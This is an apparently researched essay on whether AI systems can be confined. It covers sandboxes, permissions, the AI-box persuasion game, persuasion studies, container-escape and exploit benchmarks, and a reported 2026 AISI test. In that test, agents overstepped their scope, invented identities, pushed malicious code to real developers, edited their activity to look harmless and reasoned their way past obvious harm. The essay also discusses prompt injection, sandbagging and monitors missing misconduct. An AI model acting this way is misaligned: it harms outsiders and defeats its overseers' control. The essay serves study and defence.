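1. Suppose there is a checker that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and always says correctly whether the program will do harm.
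2. Take any program T that only calculates and cannot affect the outside world, and any input I.
3. Write a new program that runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
4. The new program does harm if and only if T finishes, so the checker's verdict on it reveals whether T finishes.
5. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can work this out for every T and I. So the checker cannot exist.

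The proof is correct, but the paper's title greatly overstates the theorem. The theorem is about checking all possible programs, and many particular programs are easy to verify as harmless, such as one that prints the date and stops.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result and then describes systems it does not cover. A neural network that passes a fixed-size input through a fixed number of layers always finishes, so in principle somebody could test it on every possible input. In practice there are too many inputs to test, since a prompt of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, has 2<sup>8000</sup> possible versions, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

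An agent runs such a network in a loop that is not guaranteed to end. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that stops the agent after a set number of steps. They also describe a filter in which a judge program examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. They concede that the hard part is writing the judge, because someone has to define what it should reject.

The theorem also applies only to a checker that never errs in either direction. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if its controls block it when there is reason to predict harm and allow it to act otherwise. A checker that may reject harmless programs is possible. In the setting of the proof, it could reject every program that contains the harmful step, whether or not the program would ever reach it. Harmful steps in real programs aren't labeled, so a real checker of this kind would have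 to reject a great deal. But the theorem allows a box that is safe and overcautious, which is the oracle's trade-off in mathematical form.

Turing's result also assumes unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, so a large enough computer could always answer the question about a smaller one, though Melo and colleagues note that it would have to be far larger.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) draws a broader conclusion from Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour. But the paper's note on scope limits this conclusion to properties that depend only on a program's inputs and outputs, so it does not cover whether a computer is physically connected to a network.

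Developers can prove some things about a sandbox without predicting what the AI inside it will do. Mickens and colleagues cite projects such as seL4, which showed that developers can prove a hypervisor free of certain kinds of programming error. Such a proof holds whatever program runs inside, but it doesn't cover faulty hardware or a technician who is easily tricked.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept much of this. They say that practical methods might bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero, and that people already run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety and nothing terrible has happened. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, because it would learn and would take the state of the world as its input. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about engineering, since the theorem applies just as much to phone apps.

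### From no connection to the open internet

How capable an AI must be to do harm outside its sandbox depends on what it can already reach. The table compares four levels of connection.

| Connection | Information | Computing power and money | People and other AI systems | What the AI would still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Whatever the operators load | The machines it runs on | The staff who read its output, and any AI that monitors it | Deceive one of a few people who are on their guard |
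| Controlled gateway, such as a package mirror | Also the software on the mirror | No more, unless the gateway fails | Also anyone who relies on the same gateway | Deceive the staff, or find a flaw in one piece of software |
| Read-only browsing | Nearly everything public, including known vulnerabilities | Nothing directly | It can read about people but has no approved way to write to them | Get a request for a page to do more than fetch the page |
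| Open access | Also anything it can log in to | Servers to rent or break into, and money to earn or steal | Anyone with an email address, and other companies' chatbots and agents | Deceive or break into any one of millions of targets |

Programmers usually rely on packages, which are ready-made pieces of software downloaded from public collections. A package mirror keeps local copies, so an agent can install packages without going online. But the mirror has to download new packages, so it is usually connected to both the sandbox and the internet, and a flaw in it can let the agent get online. The OpenAI models that got online in July 2026 had been behind this type of gateway (Siddik, 2026, *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*).

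An AI limited to read-only browsing can still send messages out, because a browser fetches a page by sending its address to a server, and the address can contain a message. The AI can also change some websites just by opening a link. Rashidi describes ceLLMate, a sandbox for browsing agents that restricts network requests instead of clicks, since any change to a website has to reach the site as a request.

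Reading web pages also lets strangers influence the AI. A page can contain text that an agent will mistake for instructions, an attack called prompt injection. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), such text can make an assistant send private data to an attacker through a tool it is allowed to use. Even an AI with no tendency to escape could leak its operators' secrets this way.

Open access makes the biggest difference, partly because it gives the AI more targets and partly because its failed attempts are harder for operators to catch. In a closed test, every failed attempt happens on machines the operators can watch, but on the internet, a failed fraud attempt reaches a stranger who can delete the message but cannot switch off the AI, and who probably doesn't know an AI sent it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that in AISI's 2026 test, where the agents had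 open access from the start, they contacted real people with harmful files and planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding tools.

Internet access therefore lowers the ability an AI needs from outwitting a trained person who expects a trick to roughly what an ordinary email fraudster can do. The drop is smaller for harms that require a laboratory or a factory, because the AI must still find someone to do the physical work, although it can ask many more people online.

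### Walls and permissions

A sandbox raises the escape threshold, because an AI inside one must be better at hacking or persuasion to escape than an AI with open access. It may also give operators a warning, since an attempt to break out is easier to recognise than the misuse of access the AI already has. But a capable enough AI could still escape, because somebody has to use its output and, in most working systems, some service has to connect the sandbox to the outside.

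An agent in a flawless virtual machine can still affect systems outside it. If the agent has permission to submit code to its company's shared repository and an engineer approves the code, the company's servers will run it outside the sandbox, with whatever access those servers have. If someone has left a password to the company's cloud account among the agent's files, the agent can log in without breaking out of the virtual machine.

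Stix and colleagues advise operators to consider first where and why they will use an AI, and then its affordances. For each affordance, operators should ask whether the task requires it, identify every action it would make possible, and use permissions to limit those actions to the minimum. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege. For example, an agent that needs an email account only to read delivery notices should not be able to send anything. Stix and colleagues also warn that a future AI might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more affordances.

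Siddik applies similar thinking to tests of hacking ability, where the test environment is part of the security boundary. Before such a test, he would have researchers list every tool, credential and outbound route, then try each route to see where it leads.

Some ways of writing a restriction are much weaker than others. A deny-list blocks only the commands it names, and there are often many other commands with the same effect. Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 deny-lists from GitHub, in which an automated search found that between 69% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. Another system in the same survey checked every action against a strict policy before it ran, and attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% to zero. That result assumes that nobody has compromised the checker.

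Permissions matter even when neither the AI nor anyone else means harm, because a sandbox around the whole machine doesn't stop an agent inside it from removing the wrong folder while tidying up. Rashidi also reports that agents took well-meant actions beyond what the user had asked for at rates of up to 17.1%.

### How people run agents today

Most older writing on confinement describes an AI that is cut off from the world and talks to a few careful people, but commercial agents work very differently. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent is one of the more confined. It runs on a hosted virtual computer with limited network access, but it still acts on real websites for its users (*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 2026). *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) examined two systems with far fewer limits. Both let agents run any code with excessive privileges, unrestricted file access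 and outbound network access. Two systems are too few to show what is typical, but they show that organisations run agents like this.

Agents are also getting more tools that let them take actions. AISI analysed 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Some only read or analyse data, while "action" tools edit files, send emails or steer drones. The share of action tools rose from 27% to 65%. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that people increasingly entrust agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets. An agent with a payment tool already has access to money, which an escaped AI would otherwise have to steal.

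Coding agents are the most familiar case. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Its own agent, Claude Code, often works directly on a programmer's computer and was designed to ask for approval before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people got tired of clicking "approve" and stopped paying close attention. They could instead use a built-in sandbox, which has to be set up again for each new capability, or turn off the requests altogether.

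Many users chose to be asked for approval less often. By June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets the AI do almost anything.

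In auto mode, a classifier judges actions in the user's place. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, has a similar mode. Cursor says its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and only about 7% of chats in that mode are interrupted at all. By these figures, the system seldom interrupts users, but they don't measure how many harmful actions it lets through.

An agent with settings like these may have no sandbox to escape, and if it needs wider access, it can ask for it. Claude Code's users turned down only 3% of individual permission requests, though most of those requests were probably reasonable. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they are capable of refusing when they look closely at what it proposes.

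## Could an AI talk its operators into letting it out?

An AI can gain access when a programmer clicks "approve" without reading, but writers on AI risk have worried more that it could persuade gatekeepers who are paying attention, know it may want to get out, and have resolved to refuse. In the early 2000s, some people in online discussions proposed keeping an advanced AI on sealed hardware, with a text channel to its programmers as its only link to the world. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would persuade someone to release it. His opponents could not imagine anything an AI could say that would change their minds, so he offered to play the AI.

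### The AI-box experiment

In the game, two people talk by text for at least two hours. One plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper has not released the AI by the end, the AI player pays them a small sum. Yudkowsky wrote down a full set of rules after his second game:

- The AI player may lie, and may threaten or bribe the gatekeeper within the story, but may not offer real money or make real threats.
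- The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. It doesn't count if the AI player tricks them into typing the words, or gets them to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to get free.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking, but can resist in any way they like, including by being illogical or dropping out of character.
- The gatekeeper decides alone, without friends or a committee. If they ask for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed.
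- If the gatekeeper runs a test on the AI within the story, the AI player makes up the result.
- Neither player reveals what happened, apart from the outcome, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell in March 2002 with $10 at stake and David McFadzean that July with $20 at stake. Both let him out. Other people then offered to play for thousands of dollars, and he accepted three of the offers. He won the first game, lost the next two and stopped playing, with three wins in five games overall.

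Others have repeated the game with mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI, against a forum user called SoundLogic. In other posts, Tuxedage reported losing once before these games and twice after them. Tuxedage recommended preparing a script and using emotional trickery, but thought the gatekeeper should win by default.

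A commenter on that post recalled, from an "extremely fallible memory", a much more lopsided series, possibly the 26 trials that Justin Corwin ran in the game's early days. In this account, every gatekeeper released the AI except one, a woman who thought the whole field of AI was immoral and at some point refused to discuss the matter further.

In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch described giving in to a housemate after about four hours, despite being certain beforehand that losing was impossible.

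### What the games can show

The games are enough to rebut the claim that prompted them. If even one gatekeeper who was sure of winning gave in, then failing to imagine a persuasive argument doesn't prove that none exists.

This assumes that the reports are true, which outsiders can hardly check. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because anyone who read a transcript could say that the winning argument would never have worked on them. But a commenter on Datawitch's post pointed out that secrecy also leaves open the possibility that the gatekeeper may have agreed to report a release that never happened, perhaps to make people take AI risk seriously. Tuxedage's win as the AI has slightly better support, since another forum user read the log and confirmed that the players had followed the rules.

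The games cannot show how often an AI would succeed. The players volunteered, SoundLogic out of curiosity about arguments they couldn't imagine. Gatekeepers who win easily may not bother to write about it, as one who had won easily suggested under Datawitch's post. Even if Yudkowsky's five opponents had been a random sample, his three wins would be compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

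The rules could favour either side. The AI player is human, has only a few hours, and cannot win by trickery or real bribes. A superhuman AI would have none of these handicaps. But the gatekeeper knows there is no real AI and would lose only a few dollars and some pride by giving in. One commenter offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody could talk them into releasing the AI, and predicted that nobody would accept. Yudkowsky's two losses also came when more money was at stake, but those opponents differed from the earlier ones in other ways, so the money may not be the reason.

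The rule about skipping the week may matter most. Asked later whether they stood by their decision, SoundLogic said that after a fair bit of thought they did not. They said the game had put them in something like a phase. A real laboratory could insist on a week's delay before any release, and by then the phase might have passed.

### From changing opinions to breaking rules

Researchers have since measured how well AI models persuade people in lower-stakes settings. In a 2025 experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, people took a multiple-choice quiz while either a human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. Both the quiz-takers and the human persuaders earned money for doing well. Claude was more persuasive than the humans in both directions, and people followed it to wrong answers even though this cost them money.

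Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, reviewed this experiment along with several earlier ones:

- In structured debates, OpenAI's GPT-4 outperformed humans 64% of the time when it could adapt its arguments to a few facts about the other person.
- Readers found arguments by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus about as persuasive as arguments by people, with no statistically detectable difference.
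- Conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted for two months.

All these models are several generations old. Persuasiveness rose with model size in two of the studies that Dassanayake and colleagues cite, so the figures probably understate what current models can do.

However, these figures measure opinions and quiz answers. Unlike changing one's mind about a conspiracy theory, copying a model's weights to an outside server breaks a rule, puts the employee's job at risk and can't be undone, and colleagues may notice it. The rule also lets the employee refuse without winning the argument, because they can agree that the AI has a point and still say that they aren't allowed to do it.

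Getting someone to break a rule can be easier than changing their opinion. An AI that wants an employee to run a program only has to make the program look like routine work, without changing any deeply held belief. Tests by Phuong and colleagues in 2024 came closer to measuring this ability, because an AI tried to get participants to click a suspicious link or run some code. But according to Dassanayake and colleagues, nobody by 2025 had tested whether a model could manipulate people to get its weights out or disable its oversight systems.

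### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026, an AI tried something similar on strangers, though nobody had planned it. AISI was comparing two simulated networks it uses to test hacking ability. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from one of them. AISI had given the agents open internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models.

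An agent acted against real people or organisations in ten of these runs. This happened in nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means, then noticed that a machine on the test network was contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share code (Constantin 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). It searched GitHub for the project it believed the machine downloaded software from. Putting malicious code in that project might get it onto the machine, a method security engineers call a supply-chain attack. But the project belonged to developers who had nothing to do with the test.

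Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, but one of the people who maintain it has to approve the change. Mythos 5 researched the maintainers and created accounts for several invented people. It submitted the malicious code and used these accounts to press a maintainer to accept it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, it replied "I don't think your warning is fair" and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also considered starting again under a new name. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the whole attempt lasted 34 hours.

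The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a purpose-built isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were vigilant, and that no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

The agents' misconduct began on 25 July, but AISI's staff did not notice it until the morning of 28 July, when a general security alert flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. They then stopped every run within an hour. By then, one agent had left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents had found and used the accounts it left behind.

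The test conditions explain part of this. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, so the model could hardly succeed within the rules. AISI also had not thought it necessary to tell the agents not to deceive people. But agents also misbehaved in some runs that included the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the nine runs and the conditions. Constantin quotes its verdict, "a serious failure of alignment". In an earlier statement that also covered its own incidents, Anthropic blamed poor operational security and its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

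AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October it had restricted internet access, added live monitoring of its tests and reviewed how it designs them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The maintainer was a gatekeeper for code. Their position was harder than that of Yudkowsky's opponents because nobody had warned them that an AI would try to manipulate them. It was also easier, because they had no duty to keep talking and could refuse a stranger's code without losing anything. The incident is good evidence that a model will try to manipulate people without being asked to. It is weaker evidence of how well a model can do so, because it was a single failed attempt against people who are used to checking strangers' work.

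### What the replays found

Mythos 5 may not have known that it was attacking real people. During the incident, it called them "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI by replaying the incident from just before the model submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has already done. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, then let the model continue. Another program simulated the response to every action, so nothing reached the internet.

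With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly, saying that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it kept attacking in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where they would say, if asked, the attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence that just three of the models, including Mythos 5, acted inconsistently with their answers.

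Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model inferred that the maintainer must be an AI. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was no evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. They take this as a sign of motivated reasoning, though they rely heavily on what models write about themselves and cannot verify it.

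Such reasoning can mislead human overseers even if the model doesn't intend to deceive them. Anthropic had a similar incident, and Järviniemi and colleagues report that the company's monitor would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's written reasoning appeared to justify it.

To find out how common this behaviour is, the researchers also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. In each one, the model could attack someone outside the exercise.

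| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
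| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, so a more skilled model with the same tendencies might well have gone further. OpenAI's later models did attack more often. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the newest one's methods included creating fake identities.

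The newer Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. The improvement could come from better values or from better detection of tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell which. GPT-6 Astra might be more careful on the real internet than it was in these runs, because in 89% of them it stated that the responses to its commands were fabricated.

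These simulations measure whether a model tries to manipulate people, but they cannot show whether real people would give in, because the people in them are simulated.

### Testing for the ability to manipulate

A developer might want to show that its model is unable to manipulate staff, so that nobody has to rely on the model's good intentions. Dassanayake and colleagues wrote a framework for showing this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that using a system in a particular setting is acceptably safe. Their setting is an AI company whose employees work with the model every day.

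The most direct way to show that a model can't manipulate its operators is to have it try to manipulate people in realistic trials and fail. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest, as an example of a passing mark, 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. If a model's true success rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of seeing no success in *n* trials would be 0.999<sup>n</sup>, which falls to 1% when *n* is about 4,600. So a developer would need to run about 4,600 trials with human participants for each task and see no successes.

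Even that might not be enough. Their example of an acceptable risk is a one-in-a-million chance per year that the model gets its own weights out. If each serious attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time, the model could make only one attempt every thousand years within that limit. To meet it, the developer would also have to show that the model rarely tries, or that safeguards would stop nearly all of its attempts.

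The framework also allows an indirect argument that the model lacks an ability needed for manipulation. It lists three such abilities, none of which is easy to test well.

Situational awareness is a model's understanding of what it is and where it is running. A public set of questions tests general self-knowledge. But to manipulate a particular company's staff, a model would also need to know who has which privileges and where the weights are kept. Tests of that knowledge would contain confidential information, so outsiders probably couldn't check them.

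The AISI incident casts some doubt on whether manipulation requires much situational awareness. Mythos 5 misunderstood its situation, or at least described it incorrectly, and this mistake helped it justify deceiving people. A developer who had measured poor situational awareness and concluded that the model was safe would have been wrong.

Strategic planning is the ability to pursue a goal over many steps and adapt after setbacks. Researchers can measure it in simulated auctions and shopping tasks, which have clear scores but bear little resemblance to an office. Keeping up a deception over days or weeks depends on this ability, because the model has to remember what it has told each person. In 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues still identified poor long-term planning as a weakness of the best models. An AI that keeps up several false identities during a 34-hour attempt has overcome some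 of that weakness.

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe and want, and what they will do as a result. Existing tests measure it with written questions, such as what one person thinks another believes. They do not test whether a model can draw out the information it needs from somebody over a long conversation, and Dassanayake and colleagues call for new tests that do.

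A model may also make up for a weakness in one ability with strength in another. If it reads people well but plans badly, it could still manipulate someone in a short conversation. Dassanayake and colleagues advise developers to allow for this when they decide how low a model must score on each ability. They consider the indirect argument generally weaker than direct trials, because it also assumes that the list of abilities covers every way a model could attack.

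Both kinds of test measure a model's ability only if the model does its best. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can try to catch this by adding random noise to the model's weights. Noise should make a model that is doing its best steadily worse, but a sandbagging model may at first improve, because the noise disrupts the sandbagging before it damages the underlying skill. No existing method catches sandbagging reliably, and the problem is especially awkward in tests of manipulation, because deceiving the testers is itself an example of the ability they are looking for.

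If a developer can't show that its model is unable to talk operators into letting it out, the developer has to argue that its safeguards would stop an attempt or that the model wouldn't make one. The safeguards in the framework include monitoring conversations between employees and the AI, limiting the information that passes between them, and training employees to resist manipulation. Dassanayake and colleagues consider current methods for showing that a model is trustworthy largely insufficient.

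### Is there a limit to persuasion?

Sceptics argue that greater intelligence may not make an AI much more persuasive, because the listener can always say no. A commenter on Tuxedage's post compared persuading the gatekeeper to persuading a two-year-old who hates you to eat vegetables. The child is far less intelligent than you but can hold out through stubbornness. A commenter on Datawitch's post said that prisoners talk to their guards all the time and almost never talk their way out. Someone replied that prisoners do escape, but most of their examples involved slipping away from an escort or breaking out, not persuading a guard.

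Both comparisons have some merit, and the prison one is based on a lot of experience. But guards don't need advice from prisoners, whereas an AI company's employees use the model because its advice is good. They would lose most of its value if they refused to be persuaded by anything it said. A request to change a security setting might come among a hundred sound technical suggestions.

The sceptics have a better argument, which is that an organisation can require several people to approve a release, impose a waiting period and forbid exceptions. Yudkowsky's rules excluded all of these safeguards, though he suggested that others try the game with a committee. Another commenter on Datawitch's post compared the problem to fire safety. Cities expect fires to start, so they separate rooms, buildings and districts to stop any one fire from burning everything down. An organisation can likewise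 assume that somebody will eventually give in, and make sure that one person's mistake is not enough to release the AI.

The usual reply is that an AI can choose whom to approach and try many times, so even a small chance of success with each person adds up. Dassanayake and colleagues note that people in many roles, at every level of a company, would use the model. It would not tire or hesitate, and it might learn about each person's motives from months of conversation. A few ambitious employees might weaken security for a large enough personal reward. Others might help in good faith because the AI had convinced them that it was a being with moral rights, or that each day's delay was causing more deaths.

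Williams and colleagues (2025, cited in Dassanayake et al.) trained language models to win users' approval. The models learned to give harmful encouragement to users who were vulnerable to it and to behave properly with everyone else. A test on a random sample of users could easily miss this behavior.

An organisation's rules help only if the AI cannot choose who applies them. Suppose a company has 200 employees, each with an independent 1% chance of going along with the AI, and nobody reports being approached. If any one employee can release the AI, it has about an 87% chance of finding someone who will. If the release needs any two employees, the chance is about 60%, and if it needs any three, about 32%. But if it needs two people the company has named in advance, the chance is one in 10,000.

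This last figure depends on the two people judging independently. If both rely on the same misleading report, which the AI may have written, whatever persuades one may also persuade the other. An AI can also forge agreement, as Mythos 5 tried to do by inventing people to support its code. Named approvers who know each other and talk in person would be harder to fool in this way than strangers on a website.

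Reporting manipulation attempts matters at least as much as resisting them. A gatekeeper in the AI-box game wins by resisting for two hours, but one at a company can also warn everyone else, so that they expect the AI's next attempt. Dassanayake and colleagues worry that many attempts would never trigger such a warning because they would look like ordinary helpful advice, spread over many conversations with different people.

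## Could an AI break out through software flaws?

A company can make its staff hard to exploit by requiring two named people to approve every release, but an AI that can break out of its sandbox doesn't need anyone's approval. Sandboxes, like other programs, have flaws. Researchers can measure an AI's ability to exploit these flaws more directly than its ability to persuade, because they can test it on real software, whereas a simulated person may not react as a real one would.

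### Known flaws, new flaws and chains

The easiest way to break out is to use a flaw that somebody else has already found. Maintainers usually publish a description of a flaw when they fix it, and sometimes a researcher publishes a working exploit too. An attacker then needs a machine whose owner hasn't installed the fix, and enough skill to adapt the exploit to it. If there is only a description, the attacker must also work out how to use the flaw to take control of the machine.

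Finding a new flaw takes more ability than exploiting a known one, because the attacker doesn't know where to look or whether there is anything to find. The code may be millions of lines long, and most of what looks suspicious is harmless. Siddik cites an experiment in which GPT-4, now several generations old, exploited 87% of a set of critical, publicly known flaws when given their descriptions, but only 7% without them.

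A single flaw is often not enough to break out. It might let an attacker read some protected memory, while other defences still stop the attacker from running code or opening files. Attackers therefore chain flaws, using what each one gives them to reach the next. The steps have to fit together, and a mistake in any of them can crash the program.

A model that succeeds at exploiting each flaw half the time will complete a chain of four about 6% of the time. If it improves to 90% per flaw, it will complete the chain about 66% of the time. So the ability to get through well-defended software can appear quite suddenly, even if the underlying skill improves steadily.

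### Getting out of a container

Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, measured how well models get out of containers, which many agent developers use as sandboxes. In their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, released in March 2026, an agent inside a container is told to get out and that a weakness exists, but not what the weakness is. It succeeds if it reads a secret from a file on the host machine. The host is itself a virtual machine, so an agent that gets out of the container is still confined.

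The benchmark has 18 tasks in three layers:

| Layer | Tasks | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration, the software that manages groups of containers | 4 | Permissions that are too broad, or exposed credentials |
| Runtime, the software that starts and runs each container | 8 | Unsafe settings, or known flaws in the runtime |
| Kernel, the core of the operating system that containers share | 6 | Known flaws that nobody has patched |

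The researchers planted all these weaknesses. Each is of a documented type, and they had a working solution for each task. They rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need to solve it, with levels 1 and 2 taking less than half an hour.

Each model had five attempts at every task. The large models escaped easily at levels 1 and 2, where the container was typically set up carelessly. At level 3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 both succeeded in 40% of attempts. No model in this first round solved any task at level 4 or 5. Across all tasks, GPT-5 succeeded 50% of the time and Opus 4.5 49%, compared with 18% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 16% for GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights anyone can download.

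GPT-5.2 scored 27%, well below its predecessor. In 92% of its failed attempts, it stopped before its budget ran out, so the lower score may reflect less persistence rather than less skill.

Many attempts cost about $1. Success rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the computing a model could use. Marchand and colleagues therefore warn that a failure on a small budget is weak evidence that the model can't exploit a flaw.

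When the researchers told two of the models which weakness to look for, Opus 4.5 roughly doubled its success on the hard tasks, while GPT-5 gained little once it had enough time to explore by itself. So on the hard tasks, GPT-5 mostly struggled to use the flaw rather than to find it.

Within two months, the benchmark was out of date because Claude Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once in five attempts. Its budget was 40 times as large as the earlier models', which accounts for some of the improvement. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding, usually because the model's exploit had crashed it.

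Mythos Preview's result shows that a model can escape a badly configured or outdated container. The benchmark excludes attacks on the hypervisor, so the result does not show that the model could escape an up-to-date virtual machine. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already advises against relying on a container alone and recommends a virtual machine as the minimum.

During development, models found four ways out of the sandbox that the researchers had not planted, two of them through default login details that nobody had changed. This may be more informative than the scores, because the team included specialists building a test of sandbox escape, and they still left flaws by mistake. Developers who set up a sandbox in a hurry will probably leave more.

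### From a crash to a working attack

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) is a benchmark of 898 flaws that had affected real software: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the engine that runs websites' code in the Chrome browser, and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, often by causing a crash. It then has two hours to turn this into an exploit that runs code without permission. OpenAI's models were attempting this benchmark in July 2026 when they began their intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face.

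Scoring has two stages. The agent must first obtain a secret that it can reach only by running such code. A second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt to check that the exploit used the flaw in question. Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human experts. One agreed with the experts on all 58 attempts and the other on 56.

The researchers ran the main tests with standard defences switched off, then switched the defences on and retested each model on the tasks it had solved.

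| Model | Obtained the secret by any flaw | Used the intended flaw | Still succeeded with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |

The third column is the official score, but the second is more relevant to escape, because an agent trying to get out can use any flaw that works. GPT-5.5 reached the secret 90 times through a flaw nobody had pointed out to it. Usually it had come across a more useful flaw near the intended one. Less often, agents decided the intended flaw was unusable and looked for another.

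The Linux kernel tasks come closest to a real escape, since the agent starts inside a sandbox and has to take over the kernel to reach the secret. They were also the hardest. GPT-5.5 solved 22 of the 193, Mythos Preview solved 12, and no other model solved more than one. With defences on, GPT-5.5's total fell to eight and Mythos Preview's to three.

Newer models score much higher. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a security model, to selected customers in November 2026. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Mythos Preview's 157 successes in May amounted to a score of 17.5%. These scores are comparable only if OpenAI used similar settings and time limits.

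A perfect score is impossible because some of the flaws cannot lead to a working exploit. The benchmark's creators told the research group Epoch AI that 60–70% of the flaws are probably exploitable when defences are off. If the figure is 65% and OpenAI tested under the same conditions, GPT-6 Cyber exploited about three-quarters of the exploitable flaws.

### How large was the Mythos Preview jump?

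Claude Mythos Preview drew much attention in April 2026, partly for what it did outside benchmarks. Anthropic described an exploit in which the model chained four flaws to escape both a web browser's sandbox and the operating system's. The model also found flaws that people had missed for decades, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software.

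AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes continued improvement on individual hacking puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

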